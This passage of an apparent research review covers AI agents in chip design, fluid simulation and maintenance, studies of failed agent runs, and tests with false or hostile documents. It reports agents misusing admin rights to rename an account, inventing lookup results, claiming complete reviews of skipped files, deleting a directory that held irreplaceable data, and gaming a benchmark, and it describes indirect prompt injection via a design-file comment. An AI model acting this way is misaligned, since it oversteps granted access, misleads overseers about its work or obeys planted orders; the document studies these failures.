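In one example round, the agent launches 25 layout runs with different settings and stops them after 30 minutes. It reads the wire length, timing and power from the logs. If a run has not reached final wire routing, the agent uses an estimate from an earlier stage. It then looks for patterns in all the results so far, can call a statistical optimizer for suggestions, and chooses the next 25 combinations of settings. The score is the wire length, the shortest workable clock period or a weighted mix of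 the two, with no pass mark.

Ghose and colleagues tested the agent on three circuits in each of two manufacturing technologies and compared it with OR-AutoTuner, a strong conventional optimizer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent did 1.0% better on wire length, 1.3% better on clock period and 2.6% better on a combination of the two, with 40% fewer iterations.

The choice of model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 produced wire lengths 7.5% better than the older Sonnet 3.5 in the same loop. The published percentages together imply that the agent with Sonnet 3.5 did worse than the conventional optimizer on all three scores. Both models received the same kinds of reports from the same tools, so the gap between them is decent evidence for the graded reading of "precondition", although the newer model may also have started with better knowledge of the settings.

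The agent could also search the web and research literature for advice. With search, the mixed score was better on five of the six circuits after 200 iterations, but slightly worse on all six after 600. General advice seems to have helped while the agent had few measurements of its own, much as documents helped the EDA-scripting agent most when it couldn't run code.

### Laying out a whole chip

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the layout engineer's job. Its 353 tasks include answering questions about the field, interpreting tool reports, writing 210 scripts for commercial design programs, and producing 10 complete layouts.

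GPT-5.5, the best of 11 models on the main scripting tasks, wrote a correct script on the first attempt for 45.5% of the Synopsys IC Compiler II tasks and 42.2% of the Cadence Innovus tasks. It had no manual and could not run its scripts. Of its 52 Innovus failures, 48 had roughly the right commands but wrong details. In one case it wrote `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the failures are mostly syntax errors, but 33 of the 48 were longer scripts that could also have missing or unnecessary steps. A manual or a single error message would probably have helped the model correct many of the wrong option names, but it is less clear that either would have helped it add a missing step.

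They also conclude that models are better at reading tool reports than at deciding what to do about them, but the average scores don't support this. GPT-5.5 scored 74.6% on interpreting reports and 73.3% on finding the cause of a problem, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better at finding causes (76.2%) than at interpreting reports (64.1%). Such a difference would matter a great deal for the claim about agents, but the test had only 11 questions on reports and 21 on causes, too few to establish it.

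For the complete layouts, the team built PDAgent, a harness with separate agents for planning, running the tools, summarizing logs, debugging and optimizing. It also has a library of skills for each stage of the work, with example scripts and advice from senior engineers. With GPT-5-mini, it averaged 53 tool interactions per design. Six of the 10 layouts met their timing targets with no violations of the manufacturing rules that the tool checked. The three largest designs ended with 19 to 125 violations, and a small serial-port controller missed its timing target by 0.09 nanoseconds.

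A comparison agent with the same model searched command manuals and guidebooks instead of using the skill library. It failed to set up seven of the 10 designs and did not build a working power network for any of them. In the EDA-scripting experiment, by contrast, documents alone greatly raised the pass rate. The weaker model is probably part of the reason, since GPT-5-mini wrote only 13% of the Innovus scripts correctly. But the skill library also contains far more of the answer than a manual, which describes what each command option does. Each skill supplies a script that already worked and the reasons for its settings.

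Some errors also appear only late in the process. The layout of an encryption circuit had no rule violations from floor planning through clock distribution, but it had 303 after routing. The agent removed all of them in the next stage, but an evaluation that stopped before routing would have counted the layout as clean.

### Fluid dynamics

OpenFOAM is a free program for simulating the flow of liquids and gases. An agent has to choose the physical models, write files that describe the mesh and the conditions at its boundaries, run the solver, and extract results such as the drag on a car.

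*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested general coding harnesses on the 110 basic cases of the FoamBench benchmark. A case passes if the simulated flow is close enough to that of a reference simulation. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.4% of the cases, compared with a published 88.2% for Foam-Agent, a specialized multi-agent system. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because a later study by Qu and colleagues describes the 88.2% as the share of cases that ran.

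Claude Code passed 80.9% of FoamBench's basic cases without OpenFOAM's tutorials, 92.7% when it could choose to open them and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one. So the model mostly consulted the tutorials without being forced to. These cases are largely tutorial simulations with changed parameters, so the right tutorial contains most of the solution. Tutorials would probably help less with an unfamiliar problem. On the 16 harder FoamBench cases, *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that a single agent with access to the tutorials beat the previous best score of 0.625.

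Allowing more tool calls also raised the score, from 71.8% with two calls to 96.4% with ten. Shi and Zhang attribute the gain to the agent repairing its mistakes, but some of it must have another cause, because certain cases need extra preparation steps and cannot finish in two calls even without mistakes. Telling the agent to reflect on the files before running them made no difference. A general harness isn't always enough. On 15 tasks in COMSOL, a program that simulates several kinds of physics together, the best harness passed only five.

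OpenFOAM agents do much worse under stricter criteria. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept a simulation only if it completes, its numerical behavior is sound, and the quantities the task asks for are close enough to a reference. They also wrote ExtFoamBench, a set of 100 harder tasks on subjects such as supersonic jets, rising bubbles and stirred reactors. The results below are for their own harness, EasyFoam, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

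| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed | Completed and numerically sound | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench, basic and harder cases | 126 | 123 | 94 | 52 |
| ExtFoamBench | 100 | 72 | 62 | 6 |

Three other OpenFOAM agents, running on the same model, had no accepted results on ExtFoamBench. EasyFoam can improve its skill library from earlier runs. The improved library raised the number of accepted results from two to five on 25 ExtFoamBench tasks that EasyFoam had not used to improve it.

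The low acceptance rate may be partly due to the references, which are themselves simulations. Yin and colleagues repeated one reference simulation from each of the ten groups of tasks, both unchanged and with a more precise solver, and all 20 repeats passed. When they changed the physics, for example by reversing gravity, all ten altered simulations failed. These tests show that the criteria catch large errors, but not that they would accept a simulation that a competent engineer had set up differently. Still, doubling the permitted errors raised the number of accepted ExtFoamBench results only from six to nine, so most failures were not close to passing.

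On 63 FoamBench tasks, letting the EasyFoam agent repair its work raised the number of completed simulations from 51 to 63, but the number of accepted ones only from 31 to 35. OpenFOAM's feedback clearly shows when a run has crashed, but rarely shows when a drag coefficient is wrong.

In one case, a tutorial introduced an error that the solver didn't report. The task required 500 solver iterations for flow through a bend, but the agent's files contained a stopping rule from the tutorial, so the solver ended normally after 145. A version of the agent that was not allowed to make repairs identified the conflict but couldn't fix it. The full version deleted the rule, ran the case again and passed.

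### Results that someone else can recompute

Even a correct simulation is of little use to an engineer who can't trace the reported numbers back to it. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 tasks about the wind around buildings. It gave up to 60 points for complete, readable files and records of the runs. The criteria for the other 40 points varied by task, but usually required a separate program to recompute the results from the raw data and compare them with a reference.

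A plain agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got at least 60 points on 28 tasks but earned points for its numbers on only six. In one task, it finished all three simulations it was supposed to compare but left the first one's raw wind speeds out of its list of evidence. Without them, the scoring program could not recompute the main result, so the agent got 60.

WindPilot, the team's harness, checks the files before the agent can submit them and identifies the file and field containing any error. With WindPilot, the same model earned points for numerical results on 17 tasks instead of six, and its average score rose from 62.5 to 72.5. In the three-simulation task, a second model session reviewed the work and found that the heat flow at the ground did not match the instructions. The agent corrected it, ran all three simulations again and scored 85.

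Qu and colleagues built WindPilot in stages. Adding the task's requirements to the prompt and giving the agent an isolated workspace did not raise the average, which was 62.3, compared with 62.6 for the plain agent on the same 28 tasks. The average rose to 70.5 only when they added checks, a reviewer and controls on running time. This fits the premise that a model doesn't automatically use what its input contains, and suggests that a requirement is more useful to the agent when a check shows where the work breaks it.

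WindPilot's checks largely overlapped with the scoring, including whether the reported numbers matched the raw data, so some improvement was to be expected. The gains were concentrated in tasks about the incoming wind, where the average score rose by 18.5 points. It rose by only about one point on the 16 tasks that required longer simulations of flow around buildings. Only three of the 30 tasks got full marks. "Usable" here means that others can recompute at least part of the result, and the result may still be wrong.

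### Equipment maintenance

Maintenance agents use records to answer questions about machines. AssetOpsBench, introduced by Patel and colleagues, has 467 scenarios in six areas of industrial operations. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), an agent working through a scenario interprets the question, chooses a specialist agent to call, fetches data from a database, configuration files or spreadsheets, and writes an answer. The records include sensor readings, known ways equipment fails, and work orders.

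Failures cluster around questions that require counting across documents, combining several sources, or following connections between machines that are only implicit in the records. For example, to count how many of a pump's repairs followed a temperature alarm, the agent has to find every repair and every alarm, then match them by machine and date. If it overlooks one record, it gets a plausible number and no error message, as with the Innovus script that missed three nets. A question-answering test that supplies the right document would not predict this failure, because a model could read each record perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

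Newer versions of the test are meant to have scenarios that are harder to memorize and less work to write. A 2025 competition drew 149 registered teams and, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), used 11 pairs of scenarios that worded the same task differently. In July 2026, *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) added electrical transformers to the benchmark, with scenarios generated from engineering standards instead of written by hand.

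In the original benchmark, a language model grades the answers, so a pass is weaker evidence than in Modelica, where a program simulates the submitted model. A grader that neither counts the repairs itself nor has the correct count may accept a wrong number in a well-written answer.

### What a pass certifies

In all of these fields, an agent revises its work until some check accepts it. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, write this condition as

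$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

where $P$ is the agent's work, $R$ the written requirements, $M$ the assumed conditions of use and $E$ the evaluator. They distinguish three gaps through which bad work can pass:

- In an evaluation gap, the check does not enforce the written requirements. PDAgent-Bench, for example, leaves out the standard comparison of the finished layout with the original circuit, so a layout with no reported violations could still contain the wrong connections.
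- In a requirement gap, the written requirements leave out something that people want.
- In a model gap, the test conditions differ from those in use. The urban wind tasks compare results with other simulations, and an agent could match those without correctly predicting the wind in a real street.

One of their examples shows two of the gaps. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. It made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test, but the new version no longer saved anything. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could regenerate them when asked. Nobody had specified that the store must keep whatever its users give it (a requirement gap), and real users don't supply predictable values (a model gap).

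A mathematical proof can close the evaluation gap, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that no one can generally show that the other two are closed, because people discover what they want by using a system and the world keeps changing. They propose a second loop in which engineers use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, assumptions and tests. Their argument is supported by cases rather than an experiment, but the cases are convincing. They include audits of leading software benchmarks, which found that vague task descriptions and faulty grading programs had led to the acceptance of solutions that should have failed.

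Chip design has the same problem at several levels, including the manufacturing rules that EDA-Scripting-Bench does not check. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026), in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, warn that at the earlier stage of circuit description, a circuit can pass basic tests while containing errors in timing or in rare situations. When a later check exposes such an error, engineers may see only a low-level symptom that is hard to trace to its source.

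An agent can write its own tests, but those may be wrong too. Xu and colleagues report that ConfiBench, the best of three systems for generating circuit tests, had a pass rate of 72%. An agent that trusted a faulty test could introduce errors into a correct circuit while trying to make it pass. CorrectBench, one of the other systems, reduces this risk by running each new test on several imperfect versions of the circuit. If nearly all of them fail in the same situation, the error is more likely to be in the test than in the circuits.

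If no check covers an error, the chance that feedback exposes it ($v$ in the three-state model) is close to zero, and even a model that reads every log perfectly will rarely fix it. In the water tank example, a model that correctly read "simulation completed" would still leave the wrong sign in place. Much of the remaining work in these fields is therefore to turn what engineers know about correct behavior into checks that an agent can run.

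How much an agent can learn from such checks also depends on their duration and cost. The times and token counts in the table are for whole tasks unless noted otherwise, and the maintenance row is an estimate based on how the benchmark works.

| Field | Speed of feedback | What ordinary feedback can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical system models in Modelica | Fast. With DeepSeek, tasks averaged about 3 minutes in Pufibara and 5 in Claude Code | Wrong physics in a model that runs | About 0.3 million tokens in Pufibara and 1.8 million in Claude Code |
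| Tuning a chip design flow | Up to 30 minutes for a batch of 25 layout runs | Final results of runs that stop early, and anything outside the chosen scores | Hundreds of layout runs. Model calls can cost less than \$10 in total |
| Laying out a chip | Results after each stage, but some errors appear only after routing | Whether the layout matches the circuit, unless someone adds that check | 0.13 to 1.6 million tokens per design, plus commercial software |
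| Fluid dynamics in OpenFOAM | Up to several hours for urban wind tasks, although WindPilot's file checks took about 20 seconds in total | Unsuitable physical models or settings, and wrong final quantities | 5 to 6 million tokens per urban wind task, plus solver time |
| Equipment maintenance | Probably seconds for each lookup | Overlooked records, wrong counts and wrong links between machines | Little computing, but a person or model must judge the answer |

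## Records of failed runs and reports from systems in use

A benchmark score shows how many designs an agent got right, but not how the agent came to submit a wrong one. Most harnesses record every action and result of each run, so researchers can work backward from the failure. Unlike planted errors, the mistakes in these records are the agents' own.

### Tracing one failure backward

Wang and colleagues explain their method using a run in which an agent worked in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to change its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after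 22 minutes without the agent copying the repository.

A label such as "waited too long" would describe the end of this run, but it wouldn't help anyone fix the agent. Wang and colleagues ask more specific questions:

| Question | Answer for this run |
|---|---|
| Where did the error enter? | In the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory |
| What carried it forward? | The agent's belief that Alex had received the question |
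| What contradicted it? | Two tool results that showed the evidence |
| Who noticed? | Nobody |
| How did the failure appear? | As 81 turns of waiting |
| Would restoring the agent's earlier state have undone the damage? | No, because the account would have kept its new name |

The tools worked and their results reached the agent, but the agent kept waiting. The run is therefore a clear example of both unused feedback and a lingering mistake. One selected run can't show how common the pattern is.

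### Ninety-five failed runs

To find out, Wang and colleagues asked the same kinds of questions about 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. These do not include the account-renaming run, which comes from a different source. Of the 95 runs, 88 come from a public collection called Who&When. It covers Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialists for each question. Anthropic's model Claude read each record in full and filled in a 38-field form, citing the specific step for each event.

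Errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. Only 11% began with an agent misreading or dropping a result. These errors, of which there were only ten, took a median of 8.5 steps to surface as a failure, compared with 5 for invented facts.

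A test of retrieval gain can detect misreading but not a lookup that the agent never made. Invented facts are also failures of grounding, and in this breakdown they were more than twice as common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, which Wang and colleagues cite, similarly found that coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

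In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), agents had the evidence in their input and didn't act on it. In 19 of these, an agent mentioned it and carried on, as when a checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. In the other 41, no agent mentioned it.

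The 88% comes from a sample of only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents ignore evidence overall. An agent that notices contrary evidence and corrects itself will often succeed, which keeps its run out of the sample. He and colleagues included successful runs in their false-booking test, and agents used the contrary evidence in about 70% of the runs in which they saw it in time. Without successful runs, it is also impossible to tell how often agents ignore such evidence without harm.

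An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34. None of the responses removed the error completely. The design made this almost inevitable, because Claude recorded the earliest error in each run whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any error that an agent had fully repaired. Agents did repair some mistakes, which is the main reason that in 11 runs the recorded error came later than the step human labelers had marked as decisive.

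When a response failed, the new plan had typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent soon returned to the same loop. The ZhuLong agent did much the same in its failed deletion job.

### Why going back is often not enough

Some harnesses save the agent's state periodically so they can return to it after a failure. Wang and colleagues judged that returning to the moment just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the other four, the error had spread to information shared by several agents. Saving the state also doesn't detect errors, so something else has to decide when to go back.

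Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments. The figure of 35 could be too low, since a model may decide differently on a second attempt, as Liu and Han's reruns showed. For engineering work it could also be too high, because 92 of the 95 runs changed no shared or outside system. A chip-design agent changes files that other people use, and restoring its memory would not undo those changes.

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls would have caught each error. An independent checker that read the unused evidence would have caught the most, 74%. But because the sample has no successful runs, they couldn't measure how often such a checker would stop an agent that had made no error.

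### A fault in the harness

Wang and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One runs ended after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent. The lead agent stopped, and the script running the experiment printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of all 184 Who&When records found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. All but one of the 26 ended with such an answer. Human annotators blamed 21 of those failures on an agent other than the lead agent, most often the one that browses the web.

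This is the study's firmest result because it comes from a text search and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It also weakens some of the other results. Of the 29 Magentic-One runs that Claude annotated, 16 ended with one of these answers, and the agents in them had no further chance to act on the contrary evidence.

The remaining limits mostly concern the annotator and the sample. No person checked a sample of Claude's annotations, although the step it chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. The team annotated fewer than half of the 203 records it had collected, and dropped seven longer than 200,000 characters, where accumulated errors might matter most. Most of the tasks were questions to answer from the web. An engineering agent gets more error messages than a web research agent does, so it might ignore contrary evidence less often, or it might ignore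 more of it because it receives more.

### Coding runs that include successes

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare failed runs with successful ones. They studied 1,794 runs, 610 of them successful, using seven models in three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed every failed run. The reviewers agreed closely, probably partly because both had started from the same draft.

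Signs of an error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). When they appeared, agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This is some of the best evidence from ordinary runs that using feedback is associated with success.

The size of the gap is misleading, though. In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses before the point of no return, after which they saw no successful correction. The median failed run reached this point at about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Many failing agents therefore had little to respond to before the cutoff, while successful agents had the whole run in which to respond. Harder tasks may also make errors less visible and failure more likely.

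Agents that caught their mistakes could usually still succeed. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. An agent that takes a long time over a repair may be working on the wrong problem. Attempts to fix a misdiagnosed cause made up 39% of the steps in failed runs after the point of no return.

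Zhao and colleagues also sorted the 1,184 failed runs by the cause of the decisive error:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the field, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable plan but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
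| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

They conclude that agents fail more often by misusing available information than by lacking ability, and attribute 57.9% of failures to such misuse. But that figure combines two different problems. In about 23% of failures, the agent had a requirement, an output or contrary evidence in its input and didn't use it properly. In another 34%, it assumed something or acted without checking. Better reading would help with the first problem, but the second requires an agent that checks before it acts. In a further 24% of failures, the agent lacked knowledge, some of which documents could supply.

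These causes overlap. In one run, an agent tried to create a folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The error "sudo: not found" meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues count this as an unchecked assumption. The agent had also misread an error message, so the 4.4% for misreading is probably too low.

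In another run, an agent based on GPT-5 tried to move into a repository's folder, but the command left it where it was and printed nothing. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

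Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This fits the premise that mistakes carry over into later steps, but hard tasks also produce clusters of errors.

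Feedback seems to explain some of the difference in how well agents recover from mistakes in different kinds of work. Agents repairing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed those mistakes. Agents doing command-line work noticed more of their mistakes but tended to stay stuck. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the richer feedback in software repair. In the three-state recovery model, noticing an error isn't enough if the agent can't find out how to fix it. The two kinds of work differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

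Studies of failed runs also miss damage in runs that pass. In one case, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark counted the run as a success.

These two studies are not fully independent, since both took many records from public collections of the same command-line benchmark and may share some runs. Task difficulty is also hard to rule out as an explanation for their results. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding runs, in which longer runs, usually associated with failure, were associated with success once the researchers accounted for difficulty. Gathering context and validating the work distinguished successful runs from failed ones, which is roughly what the claim about documents and feedback would predict.

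### Finding the responsible step automatically

People can't read thousands of long records, so several teams have tried using models to find the step where a run went wrong. If this worked well, a harness could correct an agent during a run. So far, models are much better at identifying the responsible agent than the responsible step. According to Wang and colleagues, the best method in the original Who&When work found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

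Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, did better with a method called ECHO. It shows several model sessions the steps near a suspect action in full and more distant steps in condensed form. Each session has a different analytical role, and the sessions then vote. ECHO identified the right agent in about 68% of runs and the exact step in about 28%. On the long Magentic-One runs, it chose a step within five of the correct one 61% of the time. On the shorter CaptainAgent runs, when the models also had the correct answer to the question, ECHO found the exact step 28.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for an older step-by-step method, a difference of about two runs.

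Newer models still often fail to find the first mistake in a run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest accuracy was 26.8% for software repair and 32.3% for command-line work, and accuracy fell as the records got longer.

A model might score well without understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests this by giving a simple predictor only part of a record, such as the text of one step or the names of the speakers. If the predictor still finds the labeled step, then finding it doesn't require comparing steps. Wang and colleagues report that such predictors matched GPT-4.1. The Magentic-One crashes are another problem, because a method can score well on those runs by blaming the web-browsing agent for an answer that the harness wrote.

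*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) provides labels for newer and longer runs, including 86 software repairs that average about 120 steps. Three models drafted the labels before people made the final decisions, so the drafts may have influenced those decisions.

A failed run may also have no single responsible step. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) treats a failed run as a set of linked errors. To test whether one error causes another, it repairs the first and lets the model continue, keeping every tool output unchanged. This isolates the effect that passes through the agent's reasoning. In engineering, however, much of the effect would pass through the tools. If a repaired script drew a rectangle in the right cell, the old output would still describe the wrong cell.

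Training appears to help more than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on human labels, and it located mistakes better than the six much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several runs at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on the command-line benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. Part of that gain comes from having several attempts to choose from. Stopping a bad run in time is harder than choosing among finished ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read only the beginning of each run. It detected at most 28.8% of the runs that were already beyond recovery, and it rarely gave a warning before that point. Without the task's requirements in its input, it detected 18.2%, so a monitor also needs the documents that state those requirements.

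### What builders report

Research records come mostly from benchmarks, where agents can run for as long as the rules allow. Systems in use tend to have tighter limits. Wang and colleagues cite a survey by Pan and others of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. These short runs limit how many errors accumulate. About three-quarters of the systems rely mainly on people to evaluate the work, but human checks can be unreliable. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people who oversaw a coding agent were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error.

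*From data silos to insights* (Vieira-Vieira, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail PRINCE, a system in regular use at Bayer. PRINCE searches more than 18,000 studies of drug safety and related subjects, mostly from animal tests. It began as a search tool. In March 2024 it gained a chatbot that answers questions from the reports, and in November 2024 it became a multi-agent system that can draft regulatory documents. For chip design, Li and colleagues propose the same path from question answering to agents. Bayer's experience shows that this path is workable, but not that it is necessary for building an agent.

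Most of the changes were to the harness. Kulkarni (2026) writes in *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* that early versions of PRINCE put too much into the model's input, which made the system harder to steer and evaluate. PRINCE now gives each stage only the information it needs. One stage plans, another searches, a third checks whether there is enough evidence and requests more if there isn't, and a fourth writes the answer with citations. When a database query fails, the model receives the query and the error message and can try up to three times.

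The builders also removed a model that reviewed each database query before it ran, because it sometimes rejected valid queries and didn't improve accuracy enough to justify the delay. Wang and colleagues found that an independent checker was the best control, but they looked at a sample of failures, which could not show these drawbacks.

Bayer's evidence that PRINCE works is thin. The team collected feedback from 15 to 20 frequent users, who rated its ease of use at 4 out of 5 but gave the chatbot only 3.1 for fully meeting their needs. Three-quarters reported spending much less time on searches. The multi-agent system improved response times for complex questions by an average of 30%. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues name several measures of answer quality, including factual correctness, but publish no scores. Kulkarni reports a "dramatic improvement" in how accurately the system chose tools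 after a planning step was added, but gives no figure. Nobody compared PRINCE with a simpler version on the same questions, so readers can't tell which changes made it more reliable, or by how much.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a team that built an internal software product without writing any code by hand. The team first put its guidance for the coding agent in one long file. This worked badly, so it switched to a short file that points to documents stored with the code. The agent could also operate the running program and read its logs. The team wrote automatic checks whose error messages explain how to fix the problem, and Ray and Goyal's experiment supports this choice. OpenAI's team estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time manual coding would have taken, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison.

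In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications from a short request. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and reports what is broken. The planner leaves out technical details because a mistake there could spread into all the later work. The evaluator had 27 criteria to test for one part of a program.

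The main comparison was a single pair of runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 built a tool for making simple video games. Working alone, the model produced a program that looked complete, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, the games were playable, but the run cost over 20 times as much. A fairer test would have given the model working alone the same budget, perhaps by letting it make 20 attempts and choosing the best. The person who designed the harness also judged the results.

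The evaluator needed a good deal of work before it was useful. In early runs, it found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the program anyway. Wang and colleagues saw the same behavior in 19 of their runs, where agents mentioned contrary evidence and carried on. Anthropic's engineer improved the evaluator over several rounds by reading its logs, finding judgments to disagree with and rewriting its instructions. Even then, it missed some bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

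Newer models allowed Anthropic to remove parts of the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it thought its context window was nearly full, so an earlier harness periodically started a fresh session with a written summary of the work. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed its work divided into short stages, and a single evaluation at the end replaced the one after each stage. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* draws the general lesson that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which can become outdated.

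This history supports part of the rival view, but the evaluator remained useful for work near the limit of the model's ability. When Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for \$124, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator was less help with the music, because Claude can't hear.

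## Tests with false, outdated or hostile documents and tool outputs

Training a model to use documents more reliably could make it easier to mislead, because an agent that follows its documents closely will also follow a bad one. There is some evidence for this. The models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained with more relevant documents did worse than the others when a test document supported a wrong answer.

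The objection is much weaker if reliable use includes rejecting bad input. In that sense, a model uses a document reliably if it relies on the contents when they are probably right for the task, and otherwise ignores them, checks them or looks for something better. Retrieval gain can't measure this, because the test supplies only correct documents. A fuller test would include at least four kinds of bad input:

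| Kind of input | Example in chip layout | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A manual page about a different command | Search again |
| Outdated | Instructions for last year's version of the program | Check the version, or try the command in the live program |
| False | A manual that gives the wrong unit for a coordinate | Compare it with another source or a measurement |
| Written to give the agent orders | A comment in a design file that tells the agent to send the file elsewhere | Carry on with the engineer's task and report the comment |

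Security researchers call the last kind indirect prompt injection, because the orders reach the agent through something it reads and not from its user.

Irrelevant documents usually do the least harm. They lowered the ChipLingo models' scores by one to five points. But *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, used to check factual claims, declined to answer any of the questions when given irrelevant passages, although it could have answered most of them from what it had learned in training. The model was right 83.7% of the time without documents and 77.6% with ordinary search results.

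### Documents that contradict what a model knows

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions about films, books and people, then repeated each question after a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

The five models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without documents, so these rates include many questions for which the model had no correct answer of its own. The first column of figures below covers only questions that the model had answered correctly, in a version of the test where the prompt also included its earlier answer. The last column covers 100 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly, and the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

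| Model | Followed the false document despite knowing the answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.6% | 50.6% |

The three models that deferred to documents most by default were also the best at resisting them when told to. Following a document is therefore partly a default behavior that an instruction can change, and a high rate of following doesn't mean that a model has lost its own knowledge. But a model that ignores its documents when told to will also ignore correct ones. The experiment didn't measure this harm because it included no correct documents. A user who puts a plain statement before a question may also want the model to accept it.

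Claude adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, but this fell to 85.1% when it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. It kept its own answer most often on well-known facts. An agent's context contains many of its own earlier statements, so the same effect may make it resist valid corrections.

Small models are worse at resisting misleading documents. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. The models repeated the passage's false claim in 59.6% of these answers, gave another wrong answer in 36.2%, and answered correctly in 4.3%. On health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that helpful documents raised the share of correct answers, harmful ones lowered it, and documents designed to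 mislead often reduced it to almost zero.

### Whether training for one behavior costs the other

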